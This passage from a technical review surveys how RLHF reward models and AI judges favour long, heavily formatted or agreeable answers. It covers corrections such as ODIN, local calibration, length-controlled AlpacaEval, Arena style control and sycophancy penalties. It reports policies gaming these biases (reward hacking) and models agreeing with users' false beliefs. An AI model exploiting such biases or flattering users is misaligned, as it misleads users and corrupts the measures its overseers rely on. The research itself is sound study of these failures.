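The same experiments compare a stronger KL penalty with several corrections. All the policies started from Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023 whose responses averaged 220 tokens. Chen and colleagues trained them with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that compares each response's reward with that of the policy's most likely response. GPT-4 then compared each policy with the starting model on 300 open-ended prompts, seeing every pair in both orders. The win score is

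$$50 + 100 \times \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{prompts}}$$

so a policy no better than the starting model scores 50.

GPT-4 tends to give longer responses higher scores, so a single win score per method would be misleading. Chen and colleagues instead trained many policies with each method and plotted its Pareto front, the best win score it reached at each average length. One method is better than another if its front is higher, meaning that it scores better at the same length.

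The PPO experiments used KL coefficients (β) of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. A larger β prevented excessive growth in length, but it also kept the policy closer to the starting model and lowered its win score. When the reward was also clipped, β made little difference to the results near the starting model's length. Raising β thus seems to have reduced length at the expense of win score, without improving the win score achievable at a given length.

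The KL penalty makes more difference when the alternative is no penalty. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts with the penalty coefficient β at 0.05 and at zero. Summaries averaged 51 tokens with the penalty and 220 without it, and GPT-4 preferred the penalised version 58% of the time. Because a good summary is short, staying closer to the starting model tended to improve the writing in this task.

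Reward clipping replaces any reward above a limit *c* with *c*, and any below −*c* with −*c*, so a response gains nothing from scoring above the limit. With a suitable limit, clipping improved PPO's results near the starting length. A limit of 1 was too tight for ReMax because it removed the difference in reward between good responses and better ones. Chen and colleagues also varied how far PPO may move in one update. Without reward clipping, smaller updates raised the front by about 2.5 points, but with clipping, the effect of update size was irregular. They concluded that no simple rule for tuning these settings would reliably give a much better front.

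Subtracting a fixed per-token penalty from the reward raised the Pareto front with both algorithms, and ODIN raised it further. Chen and colleagues ran fewer experiments with the length penalty, so a better penalty weight might have narrowed the gap.

In the main comparison, ODIN's front was above the baseline front at every length from 210 tokens upward, for both PPO and ReMax. The baseline front combined the best results from all the values of β, with and without reward clipping and length penalties. For PPO alone, the planned baseline search had 324 combinations of settings, though some runs at the lowest β never finished. ODIN's search was smaller. This is a demanding test of the correction because at each length it is compared with the best β found in the search. However, the comparison used only one small model and a judge with a known bias, and the largest β was only 0.02.

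Eight college students then compared ODIN's policies with policies trained with a length penalty. Each comparison paired two policies of similar average length and used 60 prompts, with at least three ratings per prompt. The students preferred ODIN's policy in all five comparisons, at lengths from 230 to 260 tokens, and the gap was widest at 260. Their instructions listed brevity as a virtue, but this should not have favoured either side much because the average lengths were similar.

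One sample prompt was to prove that 3 + 5 = 9. The ODIN policy replied in 18 tokens that this is incorrect and that the sum is 8. The length-penalised PPO policy used 69 tokens to give the same correction twice and invite further questions.

Training against ODIN did not damage other abilities. Scores on three benchmarks of reasoning, reading and general knowledge stayed within a fifth of a point of the starting model's. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the score rose from 32.7 to about 34.6, while policies trained on the ordinary reward scored about 33.8.

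### A small model that learns the bias

Shen and colleagues had separated length from quality a few months earlier, using two whole models instead of two heads. Their method is a product of experts, a technique from 2002 that multiplies the outputs of several models:

$$\hat r(x,y) \propto r_{\text{main}}(x,y) \cdot r_{\text{bias}}(x,y)$$

The main expert is a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The bias expert has 560 million parameters and a higher learning rate, because small models that learn fast tend to pick up simple patterns. Shen and colleagues also add random noise to the bias expert's input, which scrambles the meaning of the words but not their number. Both experts train together on the labelers' choices. If the bias expert already accounts for the choices that length explains, those choices have little effect on the main expert's training. The policy then trains on the main expert's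 scores alone.

With a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model and Anthropic's dialogue data, responses averaged 513 tokens before PPO, 689 after PPO with an ordinary reward model, and 586 after PPO with the main expert. The correction removed 103 of the 176 tokens that ordinary PPO added. Human judges preferred the corrected policy to ordinary PPO in 57.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win, and the figure was 59.6% with GPT-4 as the judge. Both policies used a KL coefficient of 0.05, so the improvement did not come from a stronger penalty.

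The loss has no explicit term for length. The method assumes that a small, noisy model will learn length and nothing else of value. Shen and colleagues tried bias experts of different sizes. The one with 560 million parameters predicted 56.4% of the labelers' choices, and one with 7.1 billion predicted 66.7%. Labelers preferred the longer response in about 58% of pairs in a subset of the same Anthropic data, so the larger bias expert must have learned more than length. If it also learned real signs of quality, the main expert will tend not to learn them.

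The separation can also be incomplete. Depending on the model, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.30, from 0.28 to 0.22, or from 0.18 to 0.15. ODIN, whose loss explicitly includes length, brought the correlation close to zero.

### Calibrating the scores afterwards

A developer who uses someone else's reward model may not be able to retrain it. The local estimate that Huang and colleagues compared with a fixed length penalty needs only a set of responses, their lengths and the scores they have already received. It treats each score as the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length. For each response the method then works as follows:

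1. Find the responses closest to it in length. In the training experiments these were a third of the dataset.
2. Fit a straight line to their scores, giving more weight to those closest in length.
3. Refit the line a few times with less weight on responses whose scores lie far from it.
4. Subtract the line's value at that length from the original score.

Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. The local method fits a new line at each length, so the correction can follow a curve and adapts to the scale of the reward model. One of the models that Huang and colleagues tested gives scores in the hundreds, so a penalty of 0.001 per character left the correlation between its scores and length at 0.31. The local method reduced that correlation to about zero.

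RewardBench tests whether a reward model can identify the better of two responses. Averaged over 33 reward models, accuracy on it rose by 2.18 points with the fixed penalty, 2.93 with the local method and 3.11 with the penalty followed by the local method. Individual models' results ranged from a gain of about nine points to a loss of about one.

Part of this gain probably comes from the test itself, because RewardBench favors short answers and almost any correction for length will raise scores on it. Always choosing the shorter response gives 60% accuracy on RewardBench, and about 90% on its hardest set of chat questions. Huang and colleagues also multiplied the correction by a constant to make it weaker or stronger. The largest gain, 3.14 points, came with a constant of 1.4, which makes the reward model prefer short answers instead of ignoring length.

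The training results are better evidence. Huang and colleagues repeated the DPO experiment from the previous section with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

| | Length-adjusted win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 47.0% | 1,521 |
| Original reward | 62.8% | 2,365 |
| Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 1,491 |
| Local calibration | 69.5% | 1,798 |

The fixed penalty made responses slightly shorter than before training. Local calibration let them grow by 18% and gave the better result. This suggests that the fixed penalty was too strong for this model, even though it hardly changed some of the 33 reward models.

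The same procedure can correct for other measurable features. When Huang and colleagues applied it to the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, the average gain on RewardBench was 1.86 points. Correcting for length and formatting together gained 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone, possibly because the two overlap and the method gives them equal importance.

Local calibration assumes that longer and shorter responses are equally good on average. Huang and colleagues point out that this fails if every prompt ends with a request to be concise. Shorter responses are then better, and calibration would remove their legitimate advantage. The adjustable constant can preserve part of that advantage if the developer knows how large that part is. The method also pools responses to different prompts, so, like ODIN's correlation, it can misjudge the bias within a prompt.

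### Training against a fitted curve

The fitted curve of Zhao and colleagues also lets the bias take any shape, but it corrects the reward model itself during training. They call the method FiMi-RM. The small network that predicts rewards from length receives the number of tokens, encoded as 32 numbers, and its training maximises the correlation between the predicted reward $\hat r$ and the actual reward *r*. The reward model, which has already had ordinary training, then trains on

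$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) + \big|\rho(r, \hat r)\big|$$

The left-hand term trains the reward model to match the labelers' choices, and the right-hand term discourages scores that can be predicted from length. The two networks alternate, each training for eight steps at a time. Causal reward models use a kernel penalty for a similar purpose. This penalty measures dependence, including nonlinear relationships.

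Zhao and colleagues report accuracy on Anthropic's dialogue data separately for pairs in which the longer response was preferred and pairs in which the shorter one was. Readers can use those figures to estimate how often each reward model chose the longer response.

| Share of pairs in which the longer response wins | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers | 58% | 58% |
| Ordinary reward model | 65% | 69% |
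| Length penalty | 63% | 66% |
| ODIN | 63% | 63% |
| Fitted curve | 57% | 54% |

ODIN again kept part of the preference for longer responses. The reward model trained against the fitted curve scored the longer response higher about as often as the labelers preferred it, or slightly less often. Its overall accuracy was within one point of the ordinary reward model's.

Zhao and colleagues also included ODIN in the win-rate comparison from the previous section. ODIN beat the linear penalty in all four settings, but by only 0.2 to 2.2 points, and the fitted curve beat ODIN in all four. With Qwen and DPO, for example, ODIN reached 58.9% with responses of 244 tokens, while the fitted curve reached 62.2% with 174 tokens. With Qwen and best-of-8, ODIN selected shorter responses than the fitted curve, at 115 tokens against 125, but still had a lower win rate.

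All the DPO runs used β = 0.1, so these results can be used to compare the corrections with one another but not with a stronger KL penalty. The method also applies one curve to every prompt. If people want long answers to some questions and short ones to others, that curve will be wrong for both.

### Letting the prompt decide

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) try to solve this problem in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* with Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), the method mentioned earlier that adjusts the length bonus to the prompt. It keeps ODIN's two heads and adds a third, *p*(*x*), that looks only at the prompt:

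$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + p(x)\,r_L(x,y)$$

Length adds nothing to the reward when *p*(*x*) is near zero, as in ODIN, but a large *p*(*x*) restores much of the response's length bonus. The heads are trained with ODIN's correlation and orthogonality losses, and an additional loss trains the quality head and the length head to each predict the labelers' choices on its own.

Bu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B on WebGPT, the dataset where Singhal and colleagues had found the strongest link between reward and length. They also tested Singhal's method of balancing the training pairs. GPT-4o compared each policy to the one trained with an ordinary reward model.

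| | Average length | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 198 | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Ordinary reward model | 261 | – | – | – |
| Balanced data | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| ALBM | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

A very large β would return the policy to the first row, with no added length and far more losses than wins. ODIN's policy wrote responses of almost the same length as the starting model's and nearly tied with the ordinary policy. It removed 55 of the 63 units of added length and lost almost none of the added quality. If GPT-4o favours longer answers, ODIN's true result is even better. Bu and colleagues did not test intermediate values of β, so a moderately stronger KL penalty might also have kept some of the quality gain. To match ODIN, it would have had to keep nearly all of that gain at almost the starting length.

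ALBM's policy beat the ordinary policy with responses 33 units shorter. It is unclear how well this result holds elsewhere, since Bu and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that length bias did not appear with every model and dataset.

The prompt head is the weak point because it learns from the same preferences as the rest of the model. If labelers overvalue length on open-ended questions in particular, *p*(*x*) will be large for those questions and will restore the bias where it is strongest. The method can identify prompts on which labelers chose longer answers, but it can't determine whether they were right to choose them.

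### Whether quality depends on length

ODIN, local calibration and the fitted curve all treat any overall relationship between reward and length as bias. If better answers tend to be longer, these methods also remove part of the reward for quality.

On held-out comparisons from OpenAssistant, ODIN's accuracy was 0.9 points below the ordinary model's. On Anthropic's dialogue data, it was about the same with Qwen and 1.4 points higher with Gemma. On WebGPT, it was 57.9%, compared with 62.2% for the ordinary model and 63.2% for ALBM. Bu and colleagues take the WebGPT result as a sign that length legitimately matters. But the held-out labels may contain the same length bias as the training data, as in the experiments with balanced data, so a drop in accuracy does not settle whether length carries information about quality.

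Bu and colleagues also divided their data into length-sensitive and length-neutral examples. On the length-sensitive ones, ODIN's policy won 26% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 40%. On the length-neutral ones, it won 30% and lost 22%. These results are consistent with removing the length bonus hurting some answers and helping others. However, the division depends on the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected responses, so a labeler's preference for length could determine an example's group, and the judge may have the same bias.

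Somewhat better evidence comes from human ratings of answers in four online forums, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. The link between ratings and length differed across the forums, so a single length correction cannot be right for all four unless the differences are themselves due to bias.

All of this evidence is observational. A more direct test changes a response's length while keeping its content the same, and Bu and colleagues used one to measure how much a reward model depends on length. They lengthened the preferred response in each pair and shortened the rejected one, then did the reverse, and compared accuracy in the two cases. An ordinary reward model's accuracy changed the most, ODIN's changed less, and ALBM's followed the differences between forums most closely.

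Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) use counterfactual rewrites of this kind to correct the reward model. They rewrite an existing response to change its length but not its content, so that the reward model can learn from the contrast. This avoids the problem with correlations across prompts, because both versions answer the same prompt. However, it assumes that the rewriting changes only length, which is hard to guarantee. A hundred extra tokens can improve an answer if they add examples, or make it worse if they repeat what it already says. If the longer version adds only repetition, a reward model that learns to score both versions equally will still score padding too highly.

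## Judges that control for length

Most of the experiments so far measured helpfulness with an AI judge, usually a version of GPT-4, and such judges tend to favour longer responses. If the judge shares the reward's bias, a correction that works can look like a loss of quality. Researchers therefore adjust the judges' verdicts for length too, usually statistically, after the judging is done.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

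AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. The model under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate.

A model can raise this win rate just by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%.

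To remove this effect, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{|y_m| - |y_b|}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here *m* is the tested model and *b* the baseline. The θs measure their general strength, and φ measures how much length affects the judge's choices. Dividing the length differences by their standard deviation, *s*, puts them on a common scale. The tanh function levels off, so very large differences count for little more than large ones. The last term accounts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline (γ) and how much that difficulty matters for each model (ψ).

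The length-controlled win rate is the regression's prediction for responses of equal length. The middle term is then zero, which leaves

$$100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose a model's responses are as long as the baseline's on half of the instructions, and the judge prefers them 40% of the time. On the other half, they are 200 tokens longer and win 70% of the time. The raw win rate is 55%. If all the instructions are equally difficult, the regression attributes the whole difference between the halves to length (φ is 1.3), and the adjusted win rate is 40%. That is too low if the responses on the second half are longer because they contain more useful information.

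The next table gives four results from the benchmark's leaderboard in March 2024.

| | Length relative to baseline | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 29.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 56% | 15.8% | 30.2% |
| Snorkel's Mistral model, DPO and best-of-16 | 128% | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Contextual's Mistral model | 123% | 33.2% | 29.7% |

Snorkel's model had more than twice GPT-4's raw win rate, but the two are level once the rates are adjusted for length. Open models trained with RLHF fell the most places in the ranking, which Dubois and colleagues take as a sign that the models' developers had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

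The adjustment also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. With so few models, the improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). When the baseline model was asked for more or less detail, its adjusted score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Some of that variation may be deserved, because a very concise answer can leave out something the user needed.

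### Style control in Chatbot Arena

People who vote in Chatbot Arena also favour long and well-formatted answers. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, added a similar correction called style control, which it explains in *Does style matter?* (2024). The site already ranked models with a Bradley–Terry regression on the votes. Style control adds terms for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. Each difference is a proportion of the two answers' total, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

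Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. At this value, one extra unit of length on the normalised scale raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56% when the models are otherwise equal. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

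When both length and formatting were controlled for, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Controlling for length alone would have moved Claude 3 Opus only to 14th, and controlling for formatting alone, to 8th. A factor with a small average effect can therefore have a large effect on a model with an unusual style.

These adjustments are observational. LMSYS gives the example of a model that explains its steps on a reasoning question. The explanation makes the answer longer and also more likely to be right, so style control may take away credit that the model earned.

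In April 2025, Arena's *Sentiment Control* added the number of emoji and the tone of the response to the list of features. Another model classified tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With these controls, Grok-3 and the special version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

Arena's *FAQ* says that style control is now part of the site's ranking model, and Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. The search ranking has defaulted to the uncontrolled version since August 2025, because style affects votes on search answers differently. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company added two more terms in May 2026, when it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. The terms control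 for users' tendency in those votes to favour the response on the left and any model from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

### What a biased judge does to the comparison with KL

A stronger KL penalty can lower a win rate both by making the policy less helpful and by shortening its responses, which then lose the bonus that the judge gives for length. A length correction also shortens responses, so they lose the same bonus even if their content is as good as before.

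Suppose preference training adds 0.6 to the log odds of beating the reference policy through better content and another 0.6 through length. Strengthening the KL penalty halves both gains, in line with the theory for weak optimization, while correcting the reward removes only the gain from length.

| | From content | From length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected reward, weak KL penalty | 0.6 | 0.6 | 77% | 65% |
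| Uncorrected reward, strong KL penalty | 0.3 | 0.3 | 65% | 57% |
| Corrected reward, weak KL penalty | 0.6 | 0 | 65% | 65% |

With a judge that doesn't control for length, the reward correction and the stronger KL penalty appear equally harmful, each lowering the win rate by 12 points. With the length-controlled judge, the stronger KL penalty lowers it by 7 points and the correction doesn't lower it at all. The raw win rate exaggerates both drops, and exaggerates the correction's more because the correction shortens responses more.

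Singhal and colleagues tripled β and measured the result with simulated preferences. On WebGPT, responses became much shorter, so some of the drop in score may come from the judge's preference for longer responses. On RLCD, the score also dropped, but responses did not become shorter, so a preference for length cannot explain the drop.

The choice of judge can reverse a result. In the chat experiments of Li and colleagues, plain GRPO raised the smaller model's score on Arena-Hard, which did not adjust for length, but lowered its score on AlpacaEval, which did. The two benchmarks also use different prompts, so length may not explain the whole difference.

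A length-controlled judge can err in the other direction. It compares responses as though they were equally long, which Dubois and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. If the extra length contained useful detail, the adjustment discards part of its value and understates the harm done by any method that cuts it. The regression also estimates φ separately for each model. If nearly all of a policy's responses are much longer than the baseline's, few comparisons are near equal length, and the adjusted win rate is an extrapolation.

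### Comparing whole curves

Experimenters can avoid the regression by comparing curves of score against length, like the Pareto fronts that Chen and colleagues plotted for ODIN. Varying β traces one curve, and varying the correction weight λ traces the other. The β curve ends at the reference policy when β is very large. The judge's length bonus is about the same for both curves at any given length, so it hardly affects which curve is higher.

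In the example above, a correction that removed only half of the length bonus would leave 0.6 from content and 0.3 from length, giving a raw win rate of 71%. The strong KL penalty leaves the same 0.3 from length and wins 65%. Because length contributes equally to both, the biased judge ranks the two methods correctly, and no one has to estimate its bias. Park and colleagues' comparison of DPO runs with equal response lengths works the same way.

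The plots also show at which lengths a method works. One method's curve may be higher near the reference policy's length and lower at longer lengths, which a single adjusted win rate would hide. A developer who wants short answers and one who can accept longer ones might then reasonably choose different methods.

Drawing the curves takes many training runs. Chen and colleagues plotted three checkpoints from each run: the one at step 500, the last one, and the one with the highest reward. The best of many noisy scores is partly luck, so a method with more runs has more chances of a lucky score. This favoured the baselines, which had the larger search, so it cannot explain ODIN's advantage.

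A judge may not treat two policies equally even if their answers have the same average length. One policy might write long answers where length raises the judge's score most, and short ones elsewhere. Two policies can also write the same number of tokens but format them very differently.

### From measuring to selecting and training

A length-controlled win rate describes a finished model. If a developer uses it to choose between checkpoints, label data or supply a reward, the process can exploit any remaining bias.

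Dubois and colleagues tested one such exploit on their own metric. They cut every GPT-4 answer to a few characters unless it was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted win rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to short length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. Discouraging large values of φ reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

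Arena explains that companies test many variants of a model under code names on its site, where people vote on them, before deciding which to release. Choosing the variant with the most votes is a form of best-of-N sampling applied to whole models instead of responses. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that companies' highest scores appear to rise with the number of models they release, though companies with more resources may also build better models.

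Such pressure can favour features that the original style control did not count, such as the emoji and enthusiasm of the special version of Llama 4 Maverick. LMArena, as the company was then called, described that version as a "customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Training also needs a score for each response or pair, while the length-controlled win rate is a single number for a model. A developer could subtract the fitted length term from the judge's log odds on every pair and train on the result. Dubois and colleagues suggest using their method in RLHF but leave this to later work. This approach is similar to the local calibration described earlier, which led to better policies from DPO. A length term fitted in advance can become inaccurate during training, as a fixed length penalty does.

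### Lists, bold text and emoji

Correcting for length leaves formatting as an easy way to gain a judge's favour, because putting a phrase in bold adds only a few characters and a length adjustment hardly affects it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured how much such features influence judges and reward models. For each feature, they collected 200 responses that contained it and paired each with an otherwise identical version without it. The table shows how often each judge preferred the version with the feature. An unbiased judge would prefer it about 50% of the time.

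| | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 62% |

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove several other biases. This training weakened the model's preference for bold text but raised its preference for lists from 68.5% to 84%. Removing some biases from a reward model can therefore strengthen one that wasn't targeted.

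Very little data is enough to create a formatting bias. Zhang and colleagues first removed every response with lists or bold text from a set of comparisons, and the resulting reward model preferred lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the response with a list was always preferred, and when these made up 0.7% of the data, the preference for lists rose to 77.5%. The same amount of data on bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

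They then trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models against a reward model with both biases. DPO on a fixed set of pairs increased the use of lists and bold text. PPO and iterative DPO, which collects new responses from the current policy in each round, increased it more. After one round on 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO did with 60,000.

All these runs had a KL penalty, with β at 0.1 for DPO and initially 0.01 for PPO, but it did not prevent the increase. Iterative DPO also replaced the reference policy after every round, which weakens the penalty over time and may explain part of the larger effect under iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues did not compare values of β in these runs. Their reward models did not control for length, so the results show how readily a policy exploits a formatting bias, but not whether correcting for length makes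 it do so more.

Deleting the biased data removed 57% of the pairs and made the reward model worse at recognising good answers. ODIN's method worked better after Zhang and colleagues adapted it, replacing length with the number of bold phrases or list items. Every response has a length, but fewer than 2% of those in one large preference dataset contain bold text, so many training batches have no bold text to correlate with the reward. They therefore grouped the pairs that contained the feature and skipped the correlation loss for batches without any. The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%. On a version of RewardBench that excluded pairs formatting might decide, accuracy fell by about one point on ordinary chat and rose by 4.6 points on reasoning.

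Like length control, the correction changed which models ranked highest. When the corrected reward model scored answers to AlpacaEval's instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third place to first, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fell from second to fifth.

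## Penalising agreement in the reward

A program can count the tokens, list items or bold phrases in a response, so a developer can penalise them without judging what the text means. Penalising sycophancy requires judging what the user believes, whether the response endorses that belief and whether the belief is false. The arithmetic is as simple as for length, since the training code only subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of each response that agrees.

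### How comparisons teach agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out that a reward model can learn to favour agreement with a false belief only from pairs in which labelers compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. If both answers agree with the user, or both correct the user, adding a point to the score of every agreeing answer would not change that difference, so these pairs have no effect on how agreement scores relative to correction.

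The size of the gap depends on the labelers' average log odds of choosing the agreeing answer:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is a random agreeing answer and $y_0$ a random correcting answer from the reference policy. If the labelers' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the data are unlimited, *B* equals the average reward for agreement minus the average reward for correction.

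Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose 92% of a model's agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 8% are absurd and win only once in 1,000 comparisons. Agreeing answers then win 55% of all comparisons, but their average reward is 0.18 points lower than that of corrections. Preference training would make the model slightly less agreeable at a very large β, but more agreeable at β = 1, where the absurd answers get almost no weight.

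Labelers may prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. If so, a developer could reduce the bias by having someone else judge the answers.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* measures how often the preferred response was the more validating one, minus how often it was the less validating one. For false claims about moral or personal matters, this margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts. It was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Across all claims, however, Anthropic's data had the largest margin, at 10.6 points compared with 8.6 for Chatbot Arena. The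 datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so the figures support the conjecture only weakly.

### How often reward models score agreement higher

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in real reward models by adding a mistaken view to factual questions. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. In others, the user challenges a correct answer with "Are you sure?"

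For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to put factual accuracy first. They scored all 128 with open reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The answers written to support the user's view had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The largest reward model did no better than the smallest.

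The two instructions may have changed more about the answers than their agreement with the user. An answer written to support the user could also sound warmer or more confident, and the experimenters did not control for length. Part of the measured preference for agreement could therefore be a preference for style.

They then tested whether these scores predict behaviour. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model without preference training wrote new answers with neither instruction, and the reward model picked the best of N. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. After PPO training, the model was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts.

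These results complicate the case for a stronger KL penalty. On more than half of the prompts, the reward was higher for correcting the user, so optimising it made the model less sycophantic. A stronger penalty would reduce both this improvement and the harm on the remaining prompts.

The same reward can also affect different kinds of sycophancy differently. In an older experiment from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, reinforcement learning on a 52-billion-parameter assistant made it more likely to slant its feedback and factual answers towards the user's views, but there was no clear trend in how often it repeated a user's mistake when the question was about something else.

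### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest penalty that keeps preference training from adding sycophancy. Let $m_1$ be the average exponential weight, $e^{r/\beta}$, of the reference policy's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ that of its correcting answers. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by their ratio:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{agree})}{\pi^*(\text{correct})} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{agree})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{correct})} \cdot \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

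Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies $m_1$ by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. The odds return to the reference policy's level when $e^{-\lambda/\beta}\, m_1 = m_0$. If $m_1$ is already smaller than $m_0$, training reduces agreement and no penalty is necessary. The correction weight is therefore

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

This penalty lowers every agreeing answer's score by the same amount, so it does not change which agreeing answers training favours over other agreeing answers, or which corrections it favours over other corrections. The policy can still learn to write clearer and better-explained corrections. Shapira and colleagues proved that, of all policies no more agreeable than the reference policy, the one trained with this penalty has the smallest KL divergence from the policy trained without it.

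The right λ depends on β, sometimes strongly. In the earlier example of rare high scores, every agreeing answer scored 1, while 99% of corrections scored 0 and the best 1% scored 10. The table gives the smallest sufficient penalty for that case and for the reverse, with the two sets of scores swapped.

| KL coefficient β | λ if the rare best answers correct the user | λ if the rare best answers agree |
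|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.40 |

A developer who measured the reward at β = 5 might conclude that no penalty was necessary. If the rare best answers agreed with the user, lowering β to 1 would then greatly increase sycophancy. Estimating $m_1$ and $m_0$ is also difficult when the best answers are rare, because a sample of 64 answers will often contain none of them.

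Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value that keeps agreement at the reference level on average. This value will be too large for prompts where the reward already favours correction and too small for those where it strongly favours agreement.

Every version of the penalty applies only to prompts that convey a false belief, so training requires a way to identify false beliefs. This is manageable for factual questions with a known answer, but often nobody can say for certain whether a user is right about a quarrel with a friend.

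The KL penalty also doesn't remove sycophancy that the reference policy already has. In the models that Yang and colleagues tested, nearly all of the sycophancy was already in the reference policy.

A larger λ can push agreement below the reference level. Lowering it from 60% to 20%, for example, means reducing the odds of agreement by a factor of six, which requires adding 1.8β to λ. A stronger KL penalty therefore requires a larger agreement penalty to correct a sycophantic reference model.

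Later training can increase agreement again. The largest rise in how often Yang and colleagues' OLMo 3 model sided with the user's opinion was 11.7 points, and it came during reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, after preference training. A penalty applied only during preference training would not have covered that stage.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They think lowering sycophancy is fairly easy with a reliable way to detect agreement. They consider it more important to learn how much of the benefit of preference training remains under the penalty, and they leave that to future experiments.

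### A probe inside the reward model

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, detected sycophancy from the reward model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes a response. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe to give sycophantic responses a positive total and other responses a negative one, then subtracted λ times that total from the reward.

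The probe needed only 398 training examples. 100 of them were multiple-choice questions about opinions on language research, and any answer that matched the user's opinion counted as sycophantic. On their own, these questions would have taught the probe to penalise all agreement, even with the statement that the earth is round. Another 100 examples therefore asked whether a film review was positive or negative, and agreement counted as sycophantic only if the user was wrong.

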